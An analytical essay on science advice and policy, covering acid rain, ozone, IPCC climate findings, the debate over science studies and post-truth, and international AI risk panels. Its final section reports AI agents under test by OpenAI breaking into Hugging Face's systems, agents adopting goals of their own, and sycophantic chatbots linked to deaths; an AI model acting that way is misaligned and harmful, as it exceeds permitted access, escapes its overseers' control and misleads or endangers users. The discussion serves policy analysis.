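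The programme that the law created cut emissions by more than required, at a fraction of the predicted cost, according to the White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*. Economists later found that most of the benefit came from people living longer because they breathed fewer fine particles. Only a small part came from lakes and forests, which had dominated the original dispute. It was therefore partly luck that Congress made a better decision than the debate about lakes could have justified.

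### Climate

The IPCC has become more certain in each report that people are warming the planet. The figures below are approximate carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement, in billions of tonnes.

| Report | What the IPCC said | Emissions that year | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | The evidence suggests a "discernible human influence" on climate | 23.5 | Agreed the Kyoto Protocol (1997) |
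| 2001 | Greenhouse gases *likely* caused most of the warming of the past 50 years (66–90 per cent) | 26 | The US rejected Kyoto (2001) |
| 2007 | The same, but *very likely* (over 90 per cent) | 31.5 | Failed to replace Kyoto at Copenhagen (2009) |
| 2013 | People are *extremely likely* to be the main cause of warming since about 1950 (over 95 per cent) | 35 | Adopted the Paris Agreement (2015) |
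| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that people have warmed the planet | 37 | Promised further cuts, still too small for the Paris goal |

The 1995 wording was a compromise. openDemocracy's *The two faces of denial* recounts that delegates tried 28 adjectives before settling on "discernible". Governments had already adopted the first climate treaty in 1992, when the IPCC's position was that the warming so far might be largely natural. As with ozone, they agreed that there was a problem before scientists had established its cause. Later certainty led quickly to tight limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, but not on greenhouse gases.

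The table cannot show what emissions would have been without the science. They might have risen faster, and the UN Environment Programme now projects less warming under existing policies than it did in 2015. Comparing countries is more informative, because their governments received the same IPCC reports, so differences in their policies must have other causes. In 2008 Britain's parliament passed a law requiring deep emissions cuts, and only a handful of members voted against it. A year later the US House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for a bill to limit American emissions, but the Senate never voted on it.

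American voters moved apart as well. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright compared Gallup polls on whether the effects of global warming had already begun. In 1997, 52 per cent of Democrats and 48 per cent of Republicans said they had. By 2008 the figures were 76 and 42 per cent. Meanwhile the IPCC had strengthened its wording on human influence from "discernible" to "very likely", so claim 3 failed badly on this question. Doubt campaigns probably contributed, but they would have had less effect if rising certainty among scientists reliably brought voters together.

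### Do better-informed people agree?

Governments do not always need public agreement. Pielke cites an American poll, taken a few months after the Montreal Protocol, in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems. But climate policy affects what people pay for fuel and heating, so public opinion is harder to ignore. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that in 2015, 87 per cent of American scientists surveyed thought climate change was mostly due to people, compared with 50 per cent of the public. According to the deficit model, teaching people more science would close the gap.

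Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,540 American adults, measuring their scientific knowledge and numeracy and asking them to rate the risk from climate change. People with higher scores rated the risk slightly lower. The correlations were −0.05 for scientific knowledge and −0.09 for numeracy, so each score alone accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

The researchers found a larger pattern when they divided people by their values. Higher scores went with slightly more worry among people who favoured equality and collective action, but with less worry among those who favoured traditional authority and free enterprise, so the gap between the groups was widest among the people with the highest scores. Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can lose that person friends, so people who are good at reasoning use the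 skill to defend what their group believes.

The survey does not establish that explanation. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that people who start with different beliefs and trust different sources will diverge in their views even if they reason honestly. Those who follow public affairs closely may simply know better what their own side thinks. In an experiment by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, more analytical participants showed no greater political bias than less analytical ones when they revised their beliefs.

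General scientific knowledge also differs from knowledge of the climate. A 2016 study in six countries by Jing Shi and colleagues found that people who knew more about the *causes* of climate change were more concerned, even after allowing for their values. But someone who rejects the human cause will get some of the questions wrong for that reason, which makes the result less decisive. The United States does seem unusual, though. A 2021 study of 64 countries by Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues found that education generally went with greater acceptance of climate change. In richer countries the link was weaker among people on the right, but it did not reverse.

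Experiments can test a narrower idea, that people would change their minds if they knew how widely scientists agree. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97 per cent of climate scientists had concluded that people are causing climate change. Participants raised their estimates of the agreement by about 13 percentage points. The researchers proposed that learning of the consensus is a "gateway" that makes people surer that warming is real, then more worried, and then more supportive of action. Kahan objected that the researchers had not shown that people who saw the message supported action more than those who had not seen it.

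The 27-country experiment by Većkalov and colleagues was large enough to detect small effects. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Effect of the consensus message |
|---|---|
| Accuracy about how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is real and caused by people | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | No direct effect found |

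Also telling people that 88 per cent of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis had no further effect. The message worked somewhat better on people who distrusted climate scientists or leaned to the right, mainly because they had underestimated the consensus more. This counts against the pessimistic reading of Kahan's survey that facts only harden people's positions.

Support for climate policy is also hard to raise with methods other than messages about consensus. Jacob Rode and colleagues pooled American experiments of many kinds in 2021 and found that attitudes to policy were harder to shift than belief in climate change. In a 63-country study in 2024, the best of 11 methods, writing a letter to someone in a future generation, raised support for climate policy by less than 3 percentage points. Researchers can take just a minute or two to correct what people think scientists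 believe. That correction may still lead to support for policy, as the gateway belief model proposes, but so far the evidence for the last step is mostly correlational.

### Tornadoes and abortion

Pielke's contrast between a tornado and abortion is in effect a hypothesis about when facts settle a dispute. It holds that facts are enough when people share the relevant values and uncertainty is low, as when a tornado is heading for their building, but that more research will not bring agreement when values conflict, as they do over abortion. The Hartwell Paper applied this contrast to climate policy.

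Acid rain fits the hypothesis fairly well. Coal miners and people who fished in Maine wanted different things, and a political bargain, not research, reconciled them. Ozone fits only after March 1988. Before then, uncertainty was high and producers had a great deal to lose, so the hypothesis predicts deadlock. Deadlock did last ten years, but it ended before the uncertainty did.

The main change was that acting became less burdensome. When a precaution is a small burden compared with the harm, everybody needs less evidence to act, so a moderately credible warning is enough without any change in values. The tornado is an extreme case, since walking down to the cellar takes almost no effort. Pielke's own history of ozone supports this reading, because he shows Congress dealing first with the uses of CFCs that were easy to replace. The contrast would be more accurate if it included the burden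 of acting alongside values and uncertainty.

In the climate dispute over the "hockey stick", a graph of temperatures over the past thousand years that shows a sharp recent rise, two critics attacked the statistics and two climate scientists defended them. Issues in Science and Technology argues that the critics were mainly trying to avoid a false alarm, while the defenders also wanted to avoid missing a real change. People who fear heavy regulation have reason to prefer the critics' standard, and people who fear flooding have reason to prefer the defenders'. These fears may explain why each side found its own standard natural, but they cannot explain why other researchers, using different methods and data, later found much the same recent warming.

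The hypothesis is also easy to apply after the fact. We can label a dispute tornado politics if it ends soon after a discovery and abortion politics if it drags on. To test the hypothesis, someone would have to classify disputes by values and cost before knowing how they ended.

### Why three histories cannot isolate a cause

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol and the first climate treaty without being certain of the cause, so certainty was not necessary for action. It was not sufficient either, since American climate policy would otherwise look very different. Some science was clearly necessary, because nobody would have regulated CFCs without Molina and Rowland's research.

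It is much harder to say how much certainty *helps*. The three problems differ in how many companies caused them, what the alternatives cost, whether one government could enforce a solution, and how sure scientists were. With three cases and at least four differences, several explanations fit equally well. Taken at face value, the comparison even suggests that certainty does harm, because scientists are surest about the cause of the problem governments have made the least progress on.

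More likely, delays in policy are partly why the science becomes firmer. When a problem is expensive to solve, opponents ask for more research and governments readily fund it, as with acid rain. Expensive problems therefore stay unsolved for longer, and scientists learn more about them. Problems that are cheap to solve leave the agenda while the science is still rough, and few people write books about them.

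Watching one participant over a short period avoids much of this difficulty. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace report, quotes this statement against the company. The Ozone Trends Panel announced its findings on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. Its costs and competitors can hardly have changed in three weeks. This is the best evidence in the three histories that firmer science can change what powerful people do, though DuPont already expected to sell the replacement.

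## Whether science studies helped post-truth politics

The deference DuPont showed to scientists in 1988 seemed rarer by 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Donald Trump. Oxford Dictionaries chose *post-truth* as its word of the year, a term for circumstances in which emotion and personal belief shape public opinion more than objective facts do. Some academics asked whether science studies had helped bring this about. *Post-truth, Anti-science, and the Science Wars*, published in *Science, Technology and Society* in 2026, still discussed the accusation.

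The accusation is mainly against *constructivists*, who study how people build scientific knowledge through work, argument and negotiation. It combines three charges:

- They supplied arguments to people who deny well-supported science.
- They weakened public trust in science.
- They left themselves unable to say why good science deserves trust.

The charge that science studies helped post-truth politics combines three claims that need different evidence. One is that lobbyists borrowed the field's arguments, which they could have done even if those arguments persuaded nobody. Another is that the field reduced trust in science, though trust could fall for reasons unrelated to universities. The third is that constructivists cannot defend good science, which could be true even if nobody outside universities had ever read them.

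### Symmetry

All three charges depend on *symmetry*, a method that the sociologist David Bloor proposed in 1976. *STS, symmetry and post-truth* (Lynch 2017) describes it as explaining true and false beliefs by the same types of cause.

For example, Bloor would ask the same questions about Gregor Mendel's followers as about Lysenko's, such as who trained them, whom they trusted and what they stood to gain. People often explain belief in Lysenko's theory of heredity by Soviet politics, and belief in Mendel's by saying that Mendel was right. But Mendel published in 1866, and few biologists took notice until 1900. His theory was equally true in both years, so its truth cannot explain the difference.

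A historian who uses symmetry can still believe that Mendel was right, but she leaves that belief out of her explanation. Lynch stresses that symmetry therefore does not debunk anything, because a social explanation of why people accept a fact is compatible with accepting it.

The method causes trouble when historians leave out the evidence. Biologists in 1900 believed Mendel's laws partly because they had bred plants and seen the ratios he predicted. Bloor allowed for causes other than social ones, but a history that described only careers and patrons would suggest that the plants had made no difference, and a reader could easily conclude that scientists believe whatever suits them.

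### The science wars and the Sokal hoax

In the 1990s some scientists attacked this kind of work in what became known as the *science wars*. The biologist Paul Gross and the mathematician Norman Levitt published *Higher Superstition* in 1994, accusing the "academic left" of hostility to science. *Truth on Fire* (Jaquiss 2023) describes a New York Academy of Sciences conference the following year that grouped science studies with creationism, astrology and belief in UFOs.

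In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published an article in *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies. He claimed that physical reality was fundamentally a social and linguistic construct, and supported this with deliberate nonsense about quantum gravity. He then revealed that the article was a hoax. The editors had not asked a physicist to review it.

The hoax showed that one journal would print nonsense that agreed with its editors' politics. It is weak evidence about science studies, because *Social Text* was not one of the field's journals and a single article cannot show what most scholars in the field believed. Sokal also invited anyone who thought the laws of physics were mere conventions to step out of his window on the 21st floor. Demeritt objects that this challenge confuses several ideas. Someone can study how physicists came to call a regularity a "law" without thinking that people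 fall because they believe in gravity.

Sokal's political worry has lasted better. He was on the left and thought that theories about the social construction of reality would not help anyone prevent global warming. The environmental sociologists Riley Dunlap and William Catton had raised a similar objection in 1994, writing that if global change was mainly a social construction, it posed little threat to humanity.

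### What Latour took back

The French sociologist Bruno Latour made his name by observing scientists in a laboratory as an anthropologist might observe a village. In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, Latour (2004) asked whether he had been wrong to help invent science studies. He had read about the Luntz memo's advice to stress scientific uncertainty, and he had spent years doing something similar. He compared the field's arguments to weapons smuggled across a border to the wrong side.

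Latour's evidence was slight, as he admitted. It included Luntz's memo, a bestseller denying that a plane had hit the Pentagon in 2001, and a neighbour who thought him naive for believing that terrorists had attacked the United States. Latour did not show that Luntz or the neighbour had learned anything from science studies. In any case, Luntz was relying on voters' respect for settled science.

Latour took back only part of what he had said, though some readers treat the essay as a full recantation. He wrote that he had been wrong to think the only effective way to criticise a fact was to turn away from it and examine the conditions that had made it possible. But he was "not trying to reverse course", he wrote, and would not give up constructivism. He wanted scholars to get closer to facts by treating them as *matters of concern*. For the ozone hole, this might mean describing the instruments,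 chemists, refrigerator makers and people at risk of skin cancer together, so that readers would see both how people constructed the claim and how much supports it.

Jaquiss quotes a later remark by Latour that nothing in the 1990s deserved to be called a war, but that "we are indeed at war" now.

### The exchange of 2017

*Post-truth?* (Sismondo 2017) denied that science studies was to blame. Sergio Sismondo, who edited *Social Studies of Science*, one of the field's main journals, wrote that when scholars say a piece of knowledge "could be otherwise", they rarely mean that it could *easily* be otherwise. Producing different knowledge would take different equipment, skills and ways of checking, which a Twitter account doesn't provide.

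Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017) replied in *STS as Science or Politics* that post-truth politics also takes hard work, since propagandists put great effort into their lies. The amount of effort therefore cannot separate knowledge from propaganda, and somebody has to say what *kind* of work makes good science. Collins and his colleagues argued that symmetry had made this harder by blurring the difference between scientific and political work. In their view, symmetry invited the scepticism about experts that populists were exploiting, whatever its proponents had intended and whether or not they had influenced anyone.

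That last qualification is a large concession. Collins and colleagues showed that a populist could accept the field's claims without inconsistency, but they did not show that any populist had heard of those claims.

Michael Lynch called it "the height of hubris" to suggest that science studies had caused post-truth politics, and asked whether anyone could trace a causal chain from the field to climate sceptics. He also pointed out that many of the disputes concerned ordinary facts, such as how many people attended Trump's inauguration. Lying about such facts does not require a theory of science. But he conceded that if scholars commonly used symmetry to disparage established science and promote alternatives, then a misunderstanding was widespread in the field. His defence therefore covers symmetry as Bloor proposed it, but does not settle how other scholars and their students used it.

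Jasanoff and Simmet (2017), in *No funeral bells*, questioned the "post" in post-truth, which implies that facts used to govern politics. In line with Jasanoff's idea of co-production, they argued that disputes over public facts have always also been disputes over how to live. American businesses distrusted the expert agencies of the 1930s and pressed for the 1946 law that let courts review the agencies' decisions. Groups across the political spectrum then used the law to contest official facts. The historian Sophia Rosenfeld (2021), in *Are we Really Past Truth?*, argued that people have fought over truth in public life since modern democracy began in the late eighteenth century.

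Pointing out that people have always had such disputes is a good answer to nostalgia, and the law of 1946 is 30 years older than Bloor's book. But the disputes could still be worse now than they were before.

### Fuller's welcome

Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, accepts that science studies helped to create post-truth and thinks it should be proud of this. In *Is STS all talk and no walk?* (Fuller, 2017), he credits the field with spreading several ideas that deniers now use, including these:

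- Scientists eventually overturn whatever currently passes for the truth.
- Scientific consensus is not natural, and people have to manufacture and maintain it.
- Who counts as an expert depends on who has power.

He argues that if creationists and people who deny climate change can use these ideas effectively, their success independently confirms the ideas. But an argument can be effective without being true. Tobacco companies persuaded many smokers with the false claim that the case against cigarettes was unproven.

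In *What are You Playing At?*, Fuller (2017) describes symmetry as an "equal time" doctrine and compares science to a game. Football teams start each match level, however badly one did last season, and he thinks scientific dissenters should get the same chance. He asks what would happen to a forecast of climate disaster in 50 years if climate theories tend to collapse after about 15 years.

The football comparison undermines his argument, because a match also has a final score, and the losers cannot demand that it start again. His figure of 15 years does not fit the history of climate science either, since the central estimate of climate sensitivity was about the same in 2021 as in 1979.

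Fuller is right that people can overstate a consensus and that dissenters are occasionally correct. He has continued to defend symmetry, most recently against the historian William Lynch in *Symmetry in World-Historic Perspective* (Fuller, 2022).

### Did deniers use the field's arguments?

Fuller is the clearest case of a scholar who supplied arguments. In 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, told teachers to present intelligent design, the idea that living things show signs of a designer, as an alternative to evolution. Parents sued, and in 2005 Fuller testified for the board as an expert witness.

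The board lost, and Fuller's testimony seems to have hurt its case. Judge John Jones cited him as agreeing that intelligent design aimed to change the ground rules of science. Fuller later wrote that the ruling had fallen back on the "brute sociological fact" that most evolutionists do not consider intelligent design science. His account omits much of the ruling, in which Jones also objected that intelligent design relies on supernatural causes, treats gaps in evolutionary theory as evidence for a designer, and repeats criticisms that biologists had refuted.

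There are a few other signs of influence. The philosopher Robert Pennock, who testified for the parents, has quoted Phillip Johnson, a founder of the intelligent design movement, as telling academics that he was a postmodernist like them with a slightly different target. In 2016 the right-wing blogger Mike Cernovich told the *New Yorker* that he had read postmodernist theory in college, and that if everything is a narrative, people need alternatives to the dominant one. The philosopher Lee McIntyre used such cases to argue that the right had developed its own postmodernism. Pellizzoni (2019), in *Innocent, Guilty or Reluctant Midwife?*, considers McIntyre's account debatable. Postmodernism is also broader than science studies, and neither Johnson's remark nor Cernovich's depends on Bloor's method.

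Jerome Ravetz, one of the inventors of post-normal science, is the nearest equivalent on climate. In February 2010, soon after hackers released the Climategate emails, he published an essay on *Watts Up With That*, a popular sceptic blog, and followed it with others. He argued that climate scientists had got into trouble by trying to do normal science in a post-normal situation, and he saw critical bloggers as part of an extended peer community. This gave sceptics a respectable reason to claim a role in judging the science.

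Many of the blog's readers attacked post-normal science as an excuse for putting politics before evidence, and some blamed it for corrupting climate research. They mostly saw themselves as defending the traditional scientific method.

Politicians who attacked climate science said much the same. Demeritt reports that Senator James Inhofe, who called man-made warming a hoax in 2003, demanded "sound science" and accused environmentalists of preferring politics to facts. Inhofe also said that some of those who warned about warming were "in it for the money". He gave a social explanation for his opponents' beliefs but credited his own side with following the facts, which Bloor had told sociologists not to do.

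The dates also suggest that science studies did not have a large influence. American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm to answer the evidence on cancer in 1953, and the "Doubt is our product" memo dates from 1969. In 1973 Tennessee passed a law requiring biology textbooks to give equal emphasis to other accounts of human origins, including Genesis. Tobacco companies and creationists had therefore found their main arguments before Bloor published his. Later campaigners could still have borrowed from science studies, but these earlier arguments were already available to them.

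Such borrowing would probably leave traces. In 1993, for example, the US Supreme Court cited a book by Jasanoff when it said judges need not exclude scientific evidence just because no journal had published it. Researchers could search the tobacco archive and the papers of climate campaigners for similar citations and for phrases that first appeared in science studies. They could also interview the people who wrote the campaigns. If several of them had learned to argue this way from the field's books or courses, the charge would be much stronger.

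### Trust in science

If constructivists did much damage, surveys should show a decline in trust. These approximate figures come from three long-running surveys. The first is from Gordon Gauchat's 2012 analysis of the US General Social Survey.

| Survey | Question | Results |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, US conservatives | A great deal of confidence in the scientific community | 48% (1974), 35% (2010) |
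| Pew Research Center, US adults | At least a fair amount of confidence in scientists | 76% (2016), 87% (April 2020), 73% (2023), 76% (2024) |
| Ipsos, British adults | Trust scientists to tell the truth | 63% (1997), 85% (2018) |

In Britain, trust rose considerably in the two decades after the science wars, then fell somewhat in the early 2020s. Jasanoff and Simmet mention another British poll, from 2016, in which 85 per cent wanted politicians to consult experts on difficult decisions. American trust was the same in 2024 as in 2016, the year of the post-truth election, and about the same in 2025. Other countries have fewer long-running surveys, but a 2025 study by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues of nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries found an average trust level of 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5.

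The decline in the United States was mostly among conservatives. Gauchat found that they had the most confidence in science in 1974 and the least by 2010, while liberals and moderates changed little. The gap widened again during the Covid-19 pandemic. Between April 2020 and late 2024, Pew's figure fell from 85 to 66 per cent among Republicans, but only from 91 to 88 per cent among Democrats.

Gauchat also found that the fall was steepest among educated conservatives. University teaching does not explain this well, because liberal students are at least as likely as conservative ones to take courses influenced by constructivism, and liberals' trust held steady. Environmental regulation, the rise of the religious right and later the arguments over lockdowns and vaccines explain the pattern better.

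The surveys cannot rule out a small effect, since trust might have been even higher without science studies. A direct test would be possible if a university used a lottery to fill a science studies course that had more applicants than places. Researchers could then compare the later views of students who got in with those of students who did not. They should ask separately about well-supported and poorly supported claims, to distinguish a course that made students doubt both the IPCC and a tobacco company's research from one that taught them to tell the two apart.

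### Saying why good science deserves trust

The remaining charge is the strongest, and it does not depend on tracing any influence. Analysts who use symmetry set aside the question of who is right, so they cannot use the method to answer it.

In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa told parliament that the drug AZT was dangerously toxic, and his government held back from using it to stop pregnant women passing HIV to their babies. Mbeki could point to published papers that supported him. Martin Weinel argued that specialists had already examined the risks and no longer took the objection seriously, and that Mbeki was therefore relying on a "counterfeit scientific controversy". A symmetrical history could explain why Mbeki and the doctors disagreed, but it would not tell a pregnant woman with HIV whether the drug worked.

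Collins and colleagues think scholars in their field already hold standards that they are reluctant to admit. These scholars are horrified when an oil company pays scientists to keep up a false controversy, a reaction that would make little sense if science were only politics. Collins and colleagues conclude that if the field cannot explain why science matters, it will be "intellectually bankrupt". In *Does Post-truth Expand or Restrict Political Choice?*, William Lynch (2022) makes the related complaint that symmetry stops scholars from criticising ideology. A historian who applied it strictly could not treat money as a special explanation for a tobacco company's false claims.

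Science Creative Quarterly's *Science Studies and its Mea Culpas* finds no evidence that science studies caused post-truth politics, but agrees with Sokal that the field weakened the left's ability to answer attacks on science. Latour's essay gives some support to Sokal's view, because in it Latour asked why it burned his tongue to say that global warming was a fact.

Jasanoff thinks that defending scientific authority more strongly will not restore trust unless experts also listen to dissent and admit where science falls short. She may be right about how to win people over, but a minister still needs to know which experts deserve trust.

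Several philosophers have answered this without giving up the idea that science is social. Jaquiss discusses Sandra Harding, who argued that all knowledge comes from some social position but one account can be "less false" than its rivals. Helen Longino came closer to offering a test in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), where she argued that a scientific community earns trust when it has places for criticism, changes its views in response, shares standards of judgement, and does not let power decide whose criticism counts. Oreskes drew on this tradition in *Why Trust Science?* (2019).

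Longino's test can distinguish between cases that symmetry alone cannot. Outsiders found a sign error in the satellite temperature record, and the team responsible corrected it, whereas the tobacco companies kept denying for decades what their critics had shown. A historian can describe both groups in entirely social terms and still have a reason to trust the satellite team more.

The charge that science studies helped post-truth politics therefore holds against scholars who relied on symmetry alone, but not against the whole field. The field did have a practical problem, though. In 2004 Bruno Latour, one of its most famous members, was still asking himself whether he could simply say that the argument over global warming was closed.

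## What international panels on AI risk take for granted

Governments now also ask expert panels to assess artificial intelligence (AI), so researchers can check whether the criticisms of the linear model apply outside environmental disputes.

The two most important assessments are the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, and a preliminary report published on 1 July by a UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the first project and co-chairs the second with the journalist Maria Ressa, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from separate groups.

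### Two panels and their rules

| | Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England | A UN General Assembly resolution of August 2025 |
| Subject | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Authors | More than 30 writers, led by the chair | 40 members, chosen from over 2,600 applicants |
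| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members |
| Policy advice | No specific recommendations | "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" |

*General-purpose AI* means systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind ChatGPT.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the Safety Report's first edition. The chair had the final say over the scope, the writers and the wording. Advisers who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say only that the writers used reviewers' comments "where appropriate".

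The UN panel has been vaguer about disagreement. Its members wrote that their report represents a "broad consensus" and that nobody is expected to endorse every point. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the panel smoothed over disagreement when its mandate is to document it. The report does describe some disputes among researchers, such as whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, but readers can't tell which points the panel's own members doubted, or how many of them did.

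Oweke reports in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own procedures. Developing countries had wanted some government guidance, while rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, members must disclose conflicts of interest, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel had not published any members' declarations.

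Neither panel has anything like the IPCC's line-by-line approval by governments, so both are closer to the sequence Peter Haas recommended, in which scientists agree among themselves before politicians get involved. But a government can more easily ignore wording it has not negotiated. The United States nominated an adviser for the first Safety Report, but it declined to back the second and is not among the 29 countries that nominated advisers for it. In February 2026 it also voted against appointing the UN panel's members, losing 117 to 2.

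### The missing designer

Jasanoff's idea of co-production is one reason to look at how the panels describe AI, because a description can make some policies easier to argue for than others. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares four official definitions. The first two come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| Definition | Where people appear |
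|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Objectives are "human-defined", and systems are "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | Neither phrase; objectives may be "explicit or implicit" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Designed to operate" returns |
| UN panel, 2026 | Systems "perceive, learn and act"; no mention of design or objectives |

Salvaggio argues that this drift turns autonomy from a choice companies make into a property of machines. Policies based on this definition may overlook the people responsible.

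He quotes the definitions accurately, though the EU's wording departs from the trend. He also says that the UN panel's definition doesn't mention humans. That is true of the passage he quotes, but in the next sentence the panel says that AI learns from "human cultural traces" such as texts and images. The panel includes people as a source of data but not as designers, which partly supports his claim.

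Elsewhere, the report does acknowledge the designers' role. The panel says that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". Salvaggio himself quotes a passage that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions.

The panel's later work gives him better evidence. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An *agent* is an AI system that plans and acts with little supervision.) On 21 September the panel released a brief on the incident. Its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), says that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", without saying who overlooked them. It also says that current training methods can lead agents "to adopt goals of their own",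 though someone chose those methods too.

The panel's best answer is that AI systems sometimes pursue objectives nobody gave them. The OECD removed "human-defined" from its definition of AI partly for this reason, and a definition that kept the phrase would fit badly with the behaviour that worries the panel most. A definition also doesn't determine who is liable. The definition in the EU AI Act lacks "human-defined" too, yet the Act places duties on the companies that provide and use AI.

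This is a good reply to the claim that the definition will determine policy, but it doesn't explain why the panel left out design. The panel could have described AI as systems that people build and train, and that may pursue objectives their makers did not intend. That description would have covered the Hugging Face incident without leaving out OpenAI.

Salvaggio also complains that the report draws its examples of harm mostly from chatbots and its examples of benefits mostly from other kinds of AI. The complaint has some merit. The benefits include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and a system that screens people in India for eye disease, while the harms include deaths linked to chatbots that agreed with whatever users believed. The panel does distinguish task-specific AI from general-purpose AI, and it says that chatbots help with writing and coding. Still, a minister who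 read only the summary might think that restricting chatbots would mean losing the protein research.

### Does AI have to spread?

In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) attacks the panel's description of its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". He argues that the UN has long treated the spread of AI as inevitable and necessary, and has asked only how more countries can join in. The panel warns that a few companies control AI, but countries that adopt it quickly will mostly depend on those companies' chips, cloud services and models, even if they build their own data centres.

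The report's account of adoption supports him. The UN panel describes a path from technology through access and adoption to economic outcomes, and lists "resistance" among the barriers. Elsewhere it reports that a translation system turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. If nurses there refused to use the system, their refusal would count as a barrier to adoption, even though the panel's own example suggests it would be sensible.

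The panel also gives more policy advice than its mandate suggests. It says that "proactive investment is needed" in the global South, and that the most urgent change in governance is to regulate how persuasive systems are built as well as what they produce. The panel, itself a UN body, also calls a UN-based platform for talks between governments and AI companies "one promising option". These may be good ideas, but recommending them goes beyond reporting evidence.

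In the panel's defence, it did not choose all of its assumptions. Governments asked it to cover opportunities as well as risks, and told it to leave out military AI. When the General Assembly appointed the members, China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. A country also needs some capacity to make an informed decision to refuse AI, because its officials have to be able to inspect a system to say what is wrong with it. The panel also says that AI is not ready for high-stakes use where nobody has adapted and tested it for the local language and culture.

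McNeil complains that the panel hides its politics and that it doesn't recommend reforms to redistribute control over AI. The two complaints are consistent if he thinks neutrality is impossible, since a panel that can't be neutral might as well be open about its choices. But a panel that recommended taking control away from American and Chinese companies would probably lose the support of the governments it is supposed to inform.

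A modest change would meet much of the objection. The panel could make its advice conditional, as Betz recommended, by saying what a country would need if it decided to adopt AI in its clinics. It could also compare that with spending the same money on nurses. Each country would then decide whether to adopt AI, which is closer to what "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" ought to mean.

The Safety Report frames its subject differently. Its 2025 edition included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but Bengio and colleagues then narrowed the report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, partly because the UN panel would cover the rest. Dividing the work is reasonable, but it leaves the older harms to the UN panel, which has a broader subject and less settled procedures.

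### Who could check the experts?

AI risk meets all four of Funtowicz and Ravetz's conditions for post-normal science. The UN panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about AI's effects on jobs, or about how far AI helps people make biological weapons. It thinks governments that wait for clear evidence could be too late to act, and the possible harms include catastrophes.

People's values also conflict, for example over *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and adapt. A health ministry may want one so that patients' data stay in the country and no foreign company can cut off access. A security agency may object that nobody can recall such a model or stop criminals from removing its safeguards. The panel accurately reports the facts behind both positions.

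An extended peer community for AI could include patients, teachers, families of people harmed by chatbots, and workers who label training data. The panels have mostly consulted other experts. Bengio and colleagues list about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies as reviewers. The civil society organisations are mostly research institutes and think tanks, with no trade union or patients' association, though they include Old Ways, New, an Indigenous-led Australian consultancy. The UN panel wrote its report within about three months of its first meeting, and said that wider consultation with "external experts" would follow.

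On some subjects, affected people clearly know things that experts may miss. Anyone who reads both English and Tigrinya could spot the insecticide mistake at once, as any Cumbrian farmer could have told officials that sheep don't eat straw. The UN panel also suggests that a scam in East Africa might use mobile money and a local language, so safeguards designed elsewhere could fail to catch it. People who use mobile money every day would be good judges of whether a safeguard would miss such a scam.

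Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, also had useful knowledge. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

The comparison with Cumbria is weaker for loss of control, when people cannot reliably direct or stop an AI system, because nobody has lifelong experience of that. Outsiders also have less to examine. Residents of Flint could collect water from their taps, but a chatbot user sees only her own conversations, while the company may have records of millions.

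Employees of AI companies see more than outsiders do. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His account is good evidence of what his colleagues believed, but their belief doesn't establish the probability of that outcome. At an event in New York on 21 September, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what can only be "plausibly extrapolated" from that knowledge, where experts still disagree.

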